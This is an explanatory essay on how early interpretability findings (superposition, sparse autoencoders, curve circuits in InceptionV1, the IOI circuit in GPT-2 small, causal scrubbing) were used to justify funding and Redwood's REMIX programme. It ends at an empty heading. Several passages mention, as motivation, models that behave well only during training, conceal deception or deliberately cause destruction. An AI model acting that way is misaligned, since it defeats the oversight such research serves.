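# How Exploratory Interpretability Results Have Justified Larger Investment

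## What interpretability research does and what it costs to scale

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, which produces the network's capabilities. Developers therefore need not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities, and in almost all cases they do not. Researchers hope that understanding these mechanisms will let them monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predict how the systems will behave in untested situations.

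Much of the early evidence came from small settings, such as a few neurons explained in an image classifier or a method tried on a language model with a single layer. Several times since 2017, researchers, companies and funders have cited an exploratory result like these as a reason for a scale-up. An exploratory result is a finding on a small model, a small sample or a single behaviour, published before anyone had tested the method at scale. A scale-up is a marked increase in the people, computing power or money committed to a research direction. To judge whether the result justified the scale-up, readers need to know what the result was about and what the extra money buys. Organisations seldom publish their reasons for approving a budget, so readers also need to distinguish reasons the decision-maker stated from reasons outsiders inferred, and both from cases where spending is only known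 to have followed a paper.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Each neuron, a single unit of the network, has one number as its activation. A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns each input into a list of 500 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a 500-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "text in Hebrew". If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could interpret a network by cataloguing its neurons one by one. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one feature, such as a curve, and little else, but such neurons are rare in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and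 to images of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its activation alone does not show which of them was present.

One prominent explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the neurons of a layer, and the network represents a feature by adding that pattern, scaled by the feature's strength, to the layer's activations. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with *d*.

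Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours and two neurons. Each colour gets an arrow of length one, and the arrows stand 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three colours and neuron 2 to green and blue, so both are polysemantic. An observer can still recover each colour by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in that colour's row, adding the products, and replacing any negative total with zero (the ReLU operation). Pure red gives activations of (1, 0). The totals for red, green and blue are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only red remains after the ReLU, at the right strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same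 geometry and notes that recovery is exact whenever a single feature is active.

Activations become ambiguous when too many features are present at once. Red, green and blue at equal strength cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as no colour at all. A dark red (one-third red, no green or blue) gives the same two numbers as a salmon pink (full red, two-thirds green, two-thirds blue). Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can be present at once. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all features are absent on any given input. This is a fair assumption for language, since few words in a text refer to any one person or belong to a passage about music.

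Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard trained tiny networks on synthetic data to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

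Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two features whose directions are at right angles in the activation space of two neurons. When both directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

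If features lie along unknown, overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. One way is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers first tried it on small language models in 2022 and 2023, and by early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues ranked the family of methods it belongs to as the most popular of its kind. The description below uses simpler notation but follows *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

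Take the activations of one layer on one piece of text, a list *x* of *n* numbers. The SAE first encodes it:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and *f* is a new, much longer list of *M* numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary. The function σ keeps few of these numbers active and sets the rest to zero. Early SAEs used the ReLU for this purpose, with help from the penalty described below. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest numbers, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every number below a learned threshold. The SAE then decodes:

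*x′* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is one direction in the space of activations, and *c* is another list of learned offsets. The reconstruction *x′* is therefore a sum of the few directions whose entries in *f* are not zero, each scaled by its entry, plus the offset. Training adjusts *E*, *b*, *D* and *c* so as to lower the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x′*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squares of the *n* differences between *x* and *x′*. In the second term, *S*(*f*) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, either as the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *f* (the L1 penalty of the early SAEs) or as the number of nonzero entries (the L0 penalty). The researchers choose λ, a positive number that sets the weight of this penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active entries and usually a worse reconstruction.

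The colours show why the penalty is there. Suppose that *M* is 3, the columns of *D* are the three arrows, the offset *c* is zero and the activations are (⅓, 0). The dark-red reading, with entries (⅓, 0, 0), and the salmon reading, with entries (1, ⅔, ⅔), both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The L1 penalty is λ/3 for the dark-red reading and 7λ/3 for the salmon reading, so training favours the dark-red one, which is the right answer only if the features really are sparse.

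Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features they may or may not match. The researchers choose the number of latents. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million in total, many of which likely overlap, so the figure is not an estimate of how many features the models contain. Latents also come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs on which a latent is most active and propose a description.

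### Probes, steering and baselines

Researchers who already know which property they want to detect can use a cheaper tool, the linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations with labelled examples. For example, researchers might collect the activations on a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, then fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The probe finds only what the labels specify. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may never use it.

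Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Typically, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. The direction may come from an SAE or from the difference between the average activations on two sets of text.

A baseline is a simpler or random method that a new method must outperform to be considered useful, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Karvonen and colleagues on a network trained on transcripts of chess games, where researchers can check every answer against the actual board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the position. SAEs trained on a network of the same design with random weights scored 0.01, and linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98. The SAEs look clearly successful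 compared with the random network, but they look less direct and less accurate than the probes.

### What a scale-up pays for

A linear probe has to be fitted separately for each property. An SAE covers one location in one layer, and Sharkey and colleagues note that it typically has more parameters (learned numbers) than the original model has at that layer. They considered it unclear whether the relative cost rises or falls as models grow. Each of the SAEs for chess and the board game Othello took under 24 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to produce the 400-odd SAEs in Gemma Scope. Even so, the suite covers only three of the 46 layers of the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

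Storage needs grow along with compute. SAEs train on billions of activation lists, and researchers often want to train several SAEs on the same data with different settings. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the activations at a single location took up about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is roughly a thousand gigabytes), and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, two hundred times as much. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the data on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing it.

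Trivial steps also become engineering projects at this scale. The activations must reach the SAE in shuffled order, or it learns spurious patterns from their order. Anthropic says its first training sets fitted on one graphics processor, where shuffling was easy, but shuffling became much harder once the data outgrew memory. Better engineering can reduce some of this work. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The figure is the company's own and covers only collection, the first stage of the work.

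Then someone has to label the latents. At one minute each, 30 million latents would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Language models can do the labelling instead, which replaces human labour with compute but adds the model's mistakes. Evaluation can take more compute than training. Shi and colleagues report that a 2026 audit of a standard SAE benchmark used 500 to 650 processor-hours for evaluation and about 84 for training the dictionaries.

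The remaining cost is researchers, who work on all of these stages and check the results. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people in the field have struggled to validate their hypotheses adequately because of the time and cognitive labour involved. This is an argument for larger teams, but it is equally a reason to doubt some of the findings that might be used to justify them.

### Evidence that can support a decision to scale

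Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The highest is that an explanation in terms of features predicts what the network will do in cases the explanation wasn't fitted to. The results researchers use to support scaling up fall at various levels, and some are more about the method's cost or reliability than about any feature.

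Human ratings are the easiest evidence of interpretability to gather. Raters look at the inputs that most activate a neuron or latent and judge what they have in common. In the automated version, a language model uses a proposed description to predict where the latent will be active. A high score shows that the description fits the activations, but not that the network uses the property described. People are also quick to see patterns, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, this method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

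Researchers test whether a model uses a latent by deleting it, amplifying it or swapping in its value from another input, then observing the output. If the behaviour changes as the latent's description predicts, its direction has a causal role, at least in the cases they tried. Without such a test, a dictionary can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which 593 of an SAE's latents clustered around one direction. The activations varied a great deal along that direction, yet disrupting it barely changed the model's output beyond the first position in the text. Even a successful intervention does not establish that the latent is the unit in which the network computes, and researchers may show only the examples that worked.

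Smooth scaling curves appeal to people allocating budgets because they forecast the likely gain from the next increase in compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), from OpenAI, reported a regular relation between the resources used for an SAE and its reconstruction error, and found that larger SAEs were generally better on its measures of latent quality. Such a curve can show that a method keeps working at the sizes tested, but it forecasts only the quantity plotted. In SAEBench, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues summarise, going from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every SAE design. For all but one design, it also worsened absorption, a fault in which a specialised latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, so that the general one stays inactive when it should be active.

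Replicating a result in other models helps show whether it was peculiar to one network. Bereska and Gavves distinguish the strong hypothesis that the same features arise in every network trained on similar data by similar techniques from the weak hypothesis that networks reach analogous solutions whose details vary. The evidence they review favours the weak hypothesis, which suggests that a method may transfer to a new model even when a particular finding does not. A finding can also transfer but matter much less in the new model. In a 2023 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Gurnee and colleagues found that deleting a neuron that responded to French text raised prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Replication also requires access to the model, and several of the measurements on commercial models come from companies'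 reports on their own systems, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Success on a downstream task, such as detecting harmful requests, is harder to achieve. Sharkey and colleagues treat a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and they judged in early 2025 that existing techniques had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons. A win shows that the method does the job better than the alternatives tested and, if costs are included, can show whether the improvement is worth the money. Neither a win nor a loss settles whether the latents match the network's features. Tasks with labelled examples also favour linear probes, whereas much of an SAE's appeal is that it might find properties nobody had thought to label. A funder who wants a better detector could therefore reasonably draw a different conclusion from an SAE's loss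 than one who hopes to find unsuspected behaviour.

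## Circuits in image models and the 2021 funding call

In the earliest case, the evidence came from close study of a few neurons in image classifiers, with causal tests but no downstream task. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, did this work with colleagues at Google and then at OpenAI between 2017 and 2021. They mainly studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network of around 10,000 neurons that classifies photographs. In a 2021 call for proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah used the results to argue for more research.

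### From pictures of neurons to circuits

Feature visualisation produces an image that shows what activates a neuron. Olah, then at Google Brain, and his co-authors described the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The procedure starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise such noise, or shift and rotate the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survive.

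A photograph that activates a neuron contains many things, and any of them might be the cause. In an optimised image, the visible pattern is there because it raised the activation. A single optimised image can still mislead. For one neuron, the image looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The 2017 article suggested from such cases that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

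The tools soon became easy for outsiders to use. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced a software library called Lucid, along with notebooks that let readers reproduce the paper's visualisations in one click.

Two years later, the group at OpenAI proposed a much more ambitious programme. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, asked what researchers would learn if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They made three claims:

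1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the space of activations.
2. Weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of each connection, join features into circuits. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

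Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues found evidence for circuits by reading the weights. In one example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. In another, a neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of a region with windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. They called this superposition and recognised the resulting polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight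 stands for 25 possible relationships.

The evidence for universality was weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four well-known image networks, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". Further investment is worth much more if the claim is true, because each circuit that researchers explain then makes the next model easier to study. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

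### How the researchers tested the curve detectors

The most thorough work concerned ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curved lines and edges in a particular range of orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them partly because curves are easy to draw, the neurons are only a few layers from the input, and most researchers already accepted that networks contain simple edge detectors. The choice made rigorous tests possible, but it also means the results come from an unusually favourable case.

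Feature visualisation of the neurons always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety. When they rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activation fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. Artificial curves activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles produced weaker responses than rounded shapes. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

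Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation. Strong activations matched his labels well, but weak ones, which are far more common, were harder to interpret. Images with a clear or imperfect curve accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The researchers put the remainder down to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. On closer inspection, many images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated did contain faint curves. The researchers acknowledged that the neuron might still have a rare second function.

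The other tests concerned how the network computes the activations. A curve detector takes its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from a simpler detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. The weights that trace the shape of the curve are positive when the two detectors have similar orientations and negative when they have opposite orientations. In effect, the network checks at each point along an arc whether a short piece of curve runs in the right direction.

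If this account is correct, a person should be able to write a curve detector without copying the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers according to their theory. The resulting detectors responded much like the originals to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations.

They then put the handwritten version into the real network. Setting the activations of the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and substituting the handwritten version recovered about half of that drop. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano singled out this experiment as the most exciting part of the work. He noted that Olah had avoided looking at the original weights while writing the first version, which reduces the chance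 that Olah copied them.

Christiano also cautioned that the sample was small enough that the improvement could be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. He added that abruptly removing neurons might do far more damage than training a network without them, in which case even a crude imitation could recover half the loss. A replacement that worked at least as well as the original would be much stronger evidence. He expected that the researchers could get a cleaner result with more effort, since their version handled only greyscale and they had spent little time on the experiment.

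The circuit has about 50,000 parameters and ends in ten of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. These ten detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another, so anyone who understands one largely understands the rest. Such symmetries can reduce the work of explaining early visual circuits by a factor of up to 50. Even so, the study took months rather than the week the researchers had first expected.

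Cammarata and colleagues did not think this ruled out explaining a whole network. In their experience, a quick look at the visualisation and some sample images usually revealed a neuron's main function, and the extra months added detail. This may be true of many neurons, but the one that appeared to detect dog heads shows that a first look can mislead. Any estimate of the work needed to explain a network therefore depends heavily on how much checking each neuron needs.

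### The case for funding

Interpretability was one of four research directions in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran from October 2021. The funder's stated reason was that a better understanding of neural networks could help researchers discover unexpected failures and help ensure that future models would not pursue undesirable objectives in situations they had not encountered in training.

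Olah wrote the longer section that set out what the funder wanted and why it might be feasible. By then he had left OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team until December 2020, and had helped start Anthropic. He based his argument on the circuits results, which he had helped produce. Open Philanthropy published his argument in the call but did not explain there how much those results influenced its decision to offer money.

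*Interpretability* (Olah, 2021) begins with the limits of testing. Developers can test for problems they anticipate, but a model may fail in ways nobody thought to check, or behave well only during training. Software engineers catch many unanticipated faults by reading code. Olah compares a network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. If researchers could translate the parameters back into understandable algorithms, auditors could inspect a network in a similar way. He cites the circuits work as proof that such a translation is possible "at least on a small scale".

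He also cited a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Researchers had found neurons related to pregnancy, mental health, parental status and other sensitive characteristics that studies of bias often neglect. One neuron related to LGBT topics raised the probability of "I feel accepted", and one related to Asian culture raised the probability of "I feel pressured". The example supports Olah's view that looking inside a model can reveal concerns nobody had thought to test for. It is weaker evidence that anyone could explain a whole network, because researchers can find an unexpected neuron without understanding most of the others.

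The aspirational goal was nevertheless to reverse-engineer an entire modern network, such as an image classifier or a language model. Olah offered three possible standards for success:

- Researchers explain every neuron, and show that each explanation follows from the weights and the explanations of neurons in the previous layer.
- They explain every parameter. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom of the image region and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom.
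- They reproduce the network with handwritten weights, using only their theory of how it works.

Olah considered all three roughly achieved for the curve circuits, but nobody had achieved any of them for a whole non-trivial network. He estimated that roughly 3,000 neurons in InceptionV1, the closest candidate, had been reverse-engineered, or about 30 per cent of the total. Few of those can have been studied for anything like the months spent on the curve detectors, and the remaining 70 per cent may well include the hardest cases.

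Olah also wrote that a complete example "might make society much more willing to invest" in this kind of work. Early results were thus a reason to fund a larger demonstration, which might in turn be a reason for further investment.

Olah was open about the main weakness, which was scale. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, published the same year, he contrasted the 50,000 parameters of the largest carefully understood circuit with the hundreds of billions in the largest language models. Even a model with 100 billion parameters is two million times the size of that circuit. Another 50-fold simplification, like the one from rotated curves, would still leave a factor of 40,000.

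Olah hoped to close the gap in several ways. Language models might contain large families of similar neurons, as vision models do. A network might also divide into parts, only some of which matter for safety. He imagined that researchers might find that 0.1 per cent of a model handled all its social reasoning, and look there for signs of deception. Automation might do some of the work, and society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. The funding call presented such ideas as subjects for research, and there was no evidence yet that they would work in language models.

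Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a separate problem because they make connections hard to interpret. An auditor can reasonably suspect bias if a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", but it is much harder to interpret an excitatory connection from a neuron for wheels, women and trees to one for cars, nurses and waterfalls. Olah asked for ways to measure the problem, train networks with less of it, or "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning.

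Open Philanthropy made the terms more generous before publishing the call. An early draft offered each project up to $750,000 over up to two years, with proposals due on 1 December 2021. The published call raised the maximum to $1 million over the same period and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, which Open Philanthropy later extended by a week. Anyone could apply, whether from a university, a company or independently. The call gives no total budget and no separate sum for interpretability, so it is unclear from the call how much money the field stood to gain.

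Open Philanthropy also limited its initial commitments, which let it support uncertain research without promising a major expansion. Grantees had to submit a short progress report every six months. Grants were not renewable, but the funder might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants.

### Christiano's argument for starting small

Christiano was more optimistic about this type of interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and he gave Olah much of the credit for championing it since then. He would have predicted that neurons in existing models had many tangled meanings, so the success in replacing some of them with simple detectors suggested that networks might remain understandable for longer than he had thought.

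The potential benefits also appealed to him. His greatest fear was that a powerful AI system would deliberately do something destructive, and he thought even a partial account of a model's reasoning could give people a clearer warning. Interpretability was also part of many proposals for training safe systems. He could not tell which would succeed, but interpretability seemed a good investment because so many of them included it.

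Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals for scaling interpretability to larger models. Christiano thought researchers should mostly set that problem aside for the time being. In his view, the field's difficulty was that researchers almost never properly understood what was happening in any part of a network, not that they had good methods that required too many resources. In his section, Olah also preferred rigorous work on a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole, and Christiano leaned slightly further in that direction.

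He gave several reasons not to worry about scale. If people learned to explain small circuits reliably, he thought there was a very good chance they could eventually automate the same steps efficiently enough for the largest models. They would learn something about the general structure of networks from each worked example, and might find a faster method that way. He also thought computing power was unlikely to be the main constraint.

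These were judgements about the future, and Christiano said that his comments were off the cuff and that he was no expert in the area. He said he would change his mind and want researchers to concentrate on scalability if they had explained many small circuits but the work was getting no easier and they were learning nothing general from it. In 2021 they had very few deep explanations of anything beyond low-level vision, so it was too early to judge whether this was the case.

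Christiano worried more about researchers moving to large models too soon. As models grow, he suggested, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts become harder. A team could therefore collect increasingly impressive examples without making progress on the parts that matter most. He recommended that a newcomer finish the work on the curve detectors and then try a neuron of similar complexity. The newcomer need not write the replacement in the network's own format, since any efficient program that did the same job would demonstrate understanding. If Christiano was right, the field in 2021 needed skilled people with time for painstaking work more urgently than it needed large amounts of computing power.

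### Grants, newcomers and the unfinished network

Open Philanthropy later published a list of successful proposals. Separately, it records a $70,000 grant to Neel Nanda for independent interpretability research. The grant page gives no date and does not mention the 2021 call, so the grant is evidence that the funder supported the field, but not that Olah's argument led to the award. The sum is also far below the $1 million maximum. Open Philanthropy (2025) later issued a broader call for technical AI safety research, covering 21 areas.

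Explaining a whole network proved difficult even for InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that earlier work had missed because no single neuron represented them. They also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to understandable features. The best-studied family of features in the best-understood network was therefore still incomplete three years after the call. These findings do not undermine the tests on the original ten neurons, but they cast doubt on using the number of explained neurons to measure progress, since some features are visible only in combinations of neurons.

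Interest in the work was growing before Open Philanthropy offered money through the call. The circuits project ran partly through an open chat group hosted by the online journal *Distill*. The group had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* appeared in 2020 and more than 600 when *Curve Circuits* came out in January 2021, though many may only have been following the discussion. *Reverse engineering*, an undated entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on such problems. Neither the group's membership nor this estimate measures how many people entered the field because of the call.

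Links from later documents are a more direct sign of its influence. In October 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research linked to both Olah's section and Christiano's comments when it invited people to Berkeley for a research programme on mechanistic interpretability. Guides for newcomers published in December 2022 and January 2023 also linked to Olah's section.

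## Redwood Research's attempt to put many people on transformer circuits

Redwood Research tried to scale interpretability by adding people rather than computing power. In October 2022 it invited researchers to spend part of the winter in Berkeley, working in parallel to explain how small language models produce particular behaviours. The most ambitious example it could cite was a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

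### A circuit for choosing the right name

The natural next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting that name indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit for the wrong name (John) from the logit for the right one (Mary). Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

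GPT-2 small, a transformer like most current language models, has 144 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find the heads that matter for the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with that head's output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only chosen later components. If the logit difference fell, the head had been passing on something the task required. They began with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and continued backwards through the model.

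The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Two other heads make the right answer less likely. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied "Mary" instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

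The researchers then tested the circuit in several ways. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average that carried no information about which name was correct. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. They left the model's other layers running throughout, and the explanation does not cover what those layers contribute.

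A circuit can pass this test and still omit heads that the model uses as backups. To test for completeness, the researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The drops were roughly equal when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two, which is 87 per cent of the full model's original score. They could seldom say what the heads in these combinations had in common.

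A simpler circuit, which lacked the backup heads and the two opposing heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It did worse than the full circuit when heads were removed at random or by class, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both.

The explanation helped the researchers find a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small rules out whichever name occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, but they still saw their work as evidence that researchers could understand large models mechanistically,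 and as an opening to study larger models and harder tasks.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Researchers can know which heads matter without knowing what they do. Redwood Research wanted a standard procedure for testing a whole explanation, so that a reviewer could judge a project without first mastering it. *Causal Scrubbing*, which Redwood published later in 2022, describes the procedure. It relies on the fact that any explanation implies that some differences between inputs do not matter for some parts of the network.

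For example, a network might receive three numbers and report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher might claim that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the claim is right, the network should still work when it processes (5, 6, 7) with A's activation taken from (8, 0, 4). C's activation could come from any input.

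Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together, working back from the output and choosing replacements at random from those the explanation permits. The researchers then measure how much of the network's performance remains. They preferred replacing activations with ones from other inputs to using zeros or averages, which a network may never encounter in normal use and which could therefore hurt its performance for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

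Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Broad accounts of the mechanism recovered 84 to 88 per cent of the model's performance, and the most detailed account recovered 72 per cent. On this scale, 100 per cent is the intact model's performance and zero is its performance with the correct answers shuffled at random.

The other test concerned induction heads, which earlier researchers had described as finding a previous occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever followed it. In a two-layer language model, this account recovered only 35 per cent of performance on text where induction is likely to help. Redwood raised the figure to 86 per cent by refining the account, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one. Many of the refinements let information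 flow along extra routes, which also left fewer activations to randomise, so the higher score does not necessarily mean a proportionate gain in understanding.

Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but cannot prove one. It cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the test data. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out components working against the behaviour, such as the two heads that do so in the IOI circuit.

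### The invitation to Berkeley

Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) announced Redwood's research programme on 27 October 2022 in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. They said they were excited by recent advances and wanted to try their methods with a larger group. The organisers expected to accept 30 to 50 people, each for at least a month, mostly in December and January. Participants needed some programming and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability. After a week of training, they would work in small groups, by default on research that Redwood staff directed. Redwood offered to pay for their housing, travel and time, but the announcement gave neither a rate of pay nor a total budget.

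Redwood Research published its reasons for this decision at the time, which is unusual. It wrote that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a major obstacle to dividing interpretability work among many people, because it expected their results to be unreliable. It thought causal scrubbing had partly removed the obstacle and planned to require the method for all serious results. It also had software for running complicated experiments quickly, and several worked examples. Redwood took the IOI study as evidence that language models contain at least some well-defined circuits, although it acknowledged that the study was much less comprehensive than the earlier work on curve detectors in image models.

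A larger collection of examples would show whether the IOI findings applied to other tasks and models. Redwood also hoped to train and perhaps hire researchers, and to practise running a large collaborative project in case AI safety one day required a huge one.

In the same announcement, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the IOI paper and one of Redwood's leaders, wrote that he thought the research would probably be worthwhile but that there were strong reasons for scepticism, so the decision rested partly on the training and experience it would provide. His main worry was that Redwood had chosen behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. Early work on how a model chooses between "is" and "was" had found a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical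 of language models than the IOI circuit. He also thought it plausible that further examples would become less valuable after about ten more projects.

REMIX went ahead, but Redwood does not appear to have published how many people attended or a full list of their findings. That leaves no good public basis for comparing what the group produced with what a few experienced researchers might have done in the same time. Some of REMIX's teaching material remained useful, since someone replying under *Causal Scrubbing* later recommended it to people learning Redwood's software.

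### Why Redwood stopped

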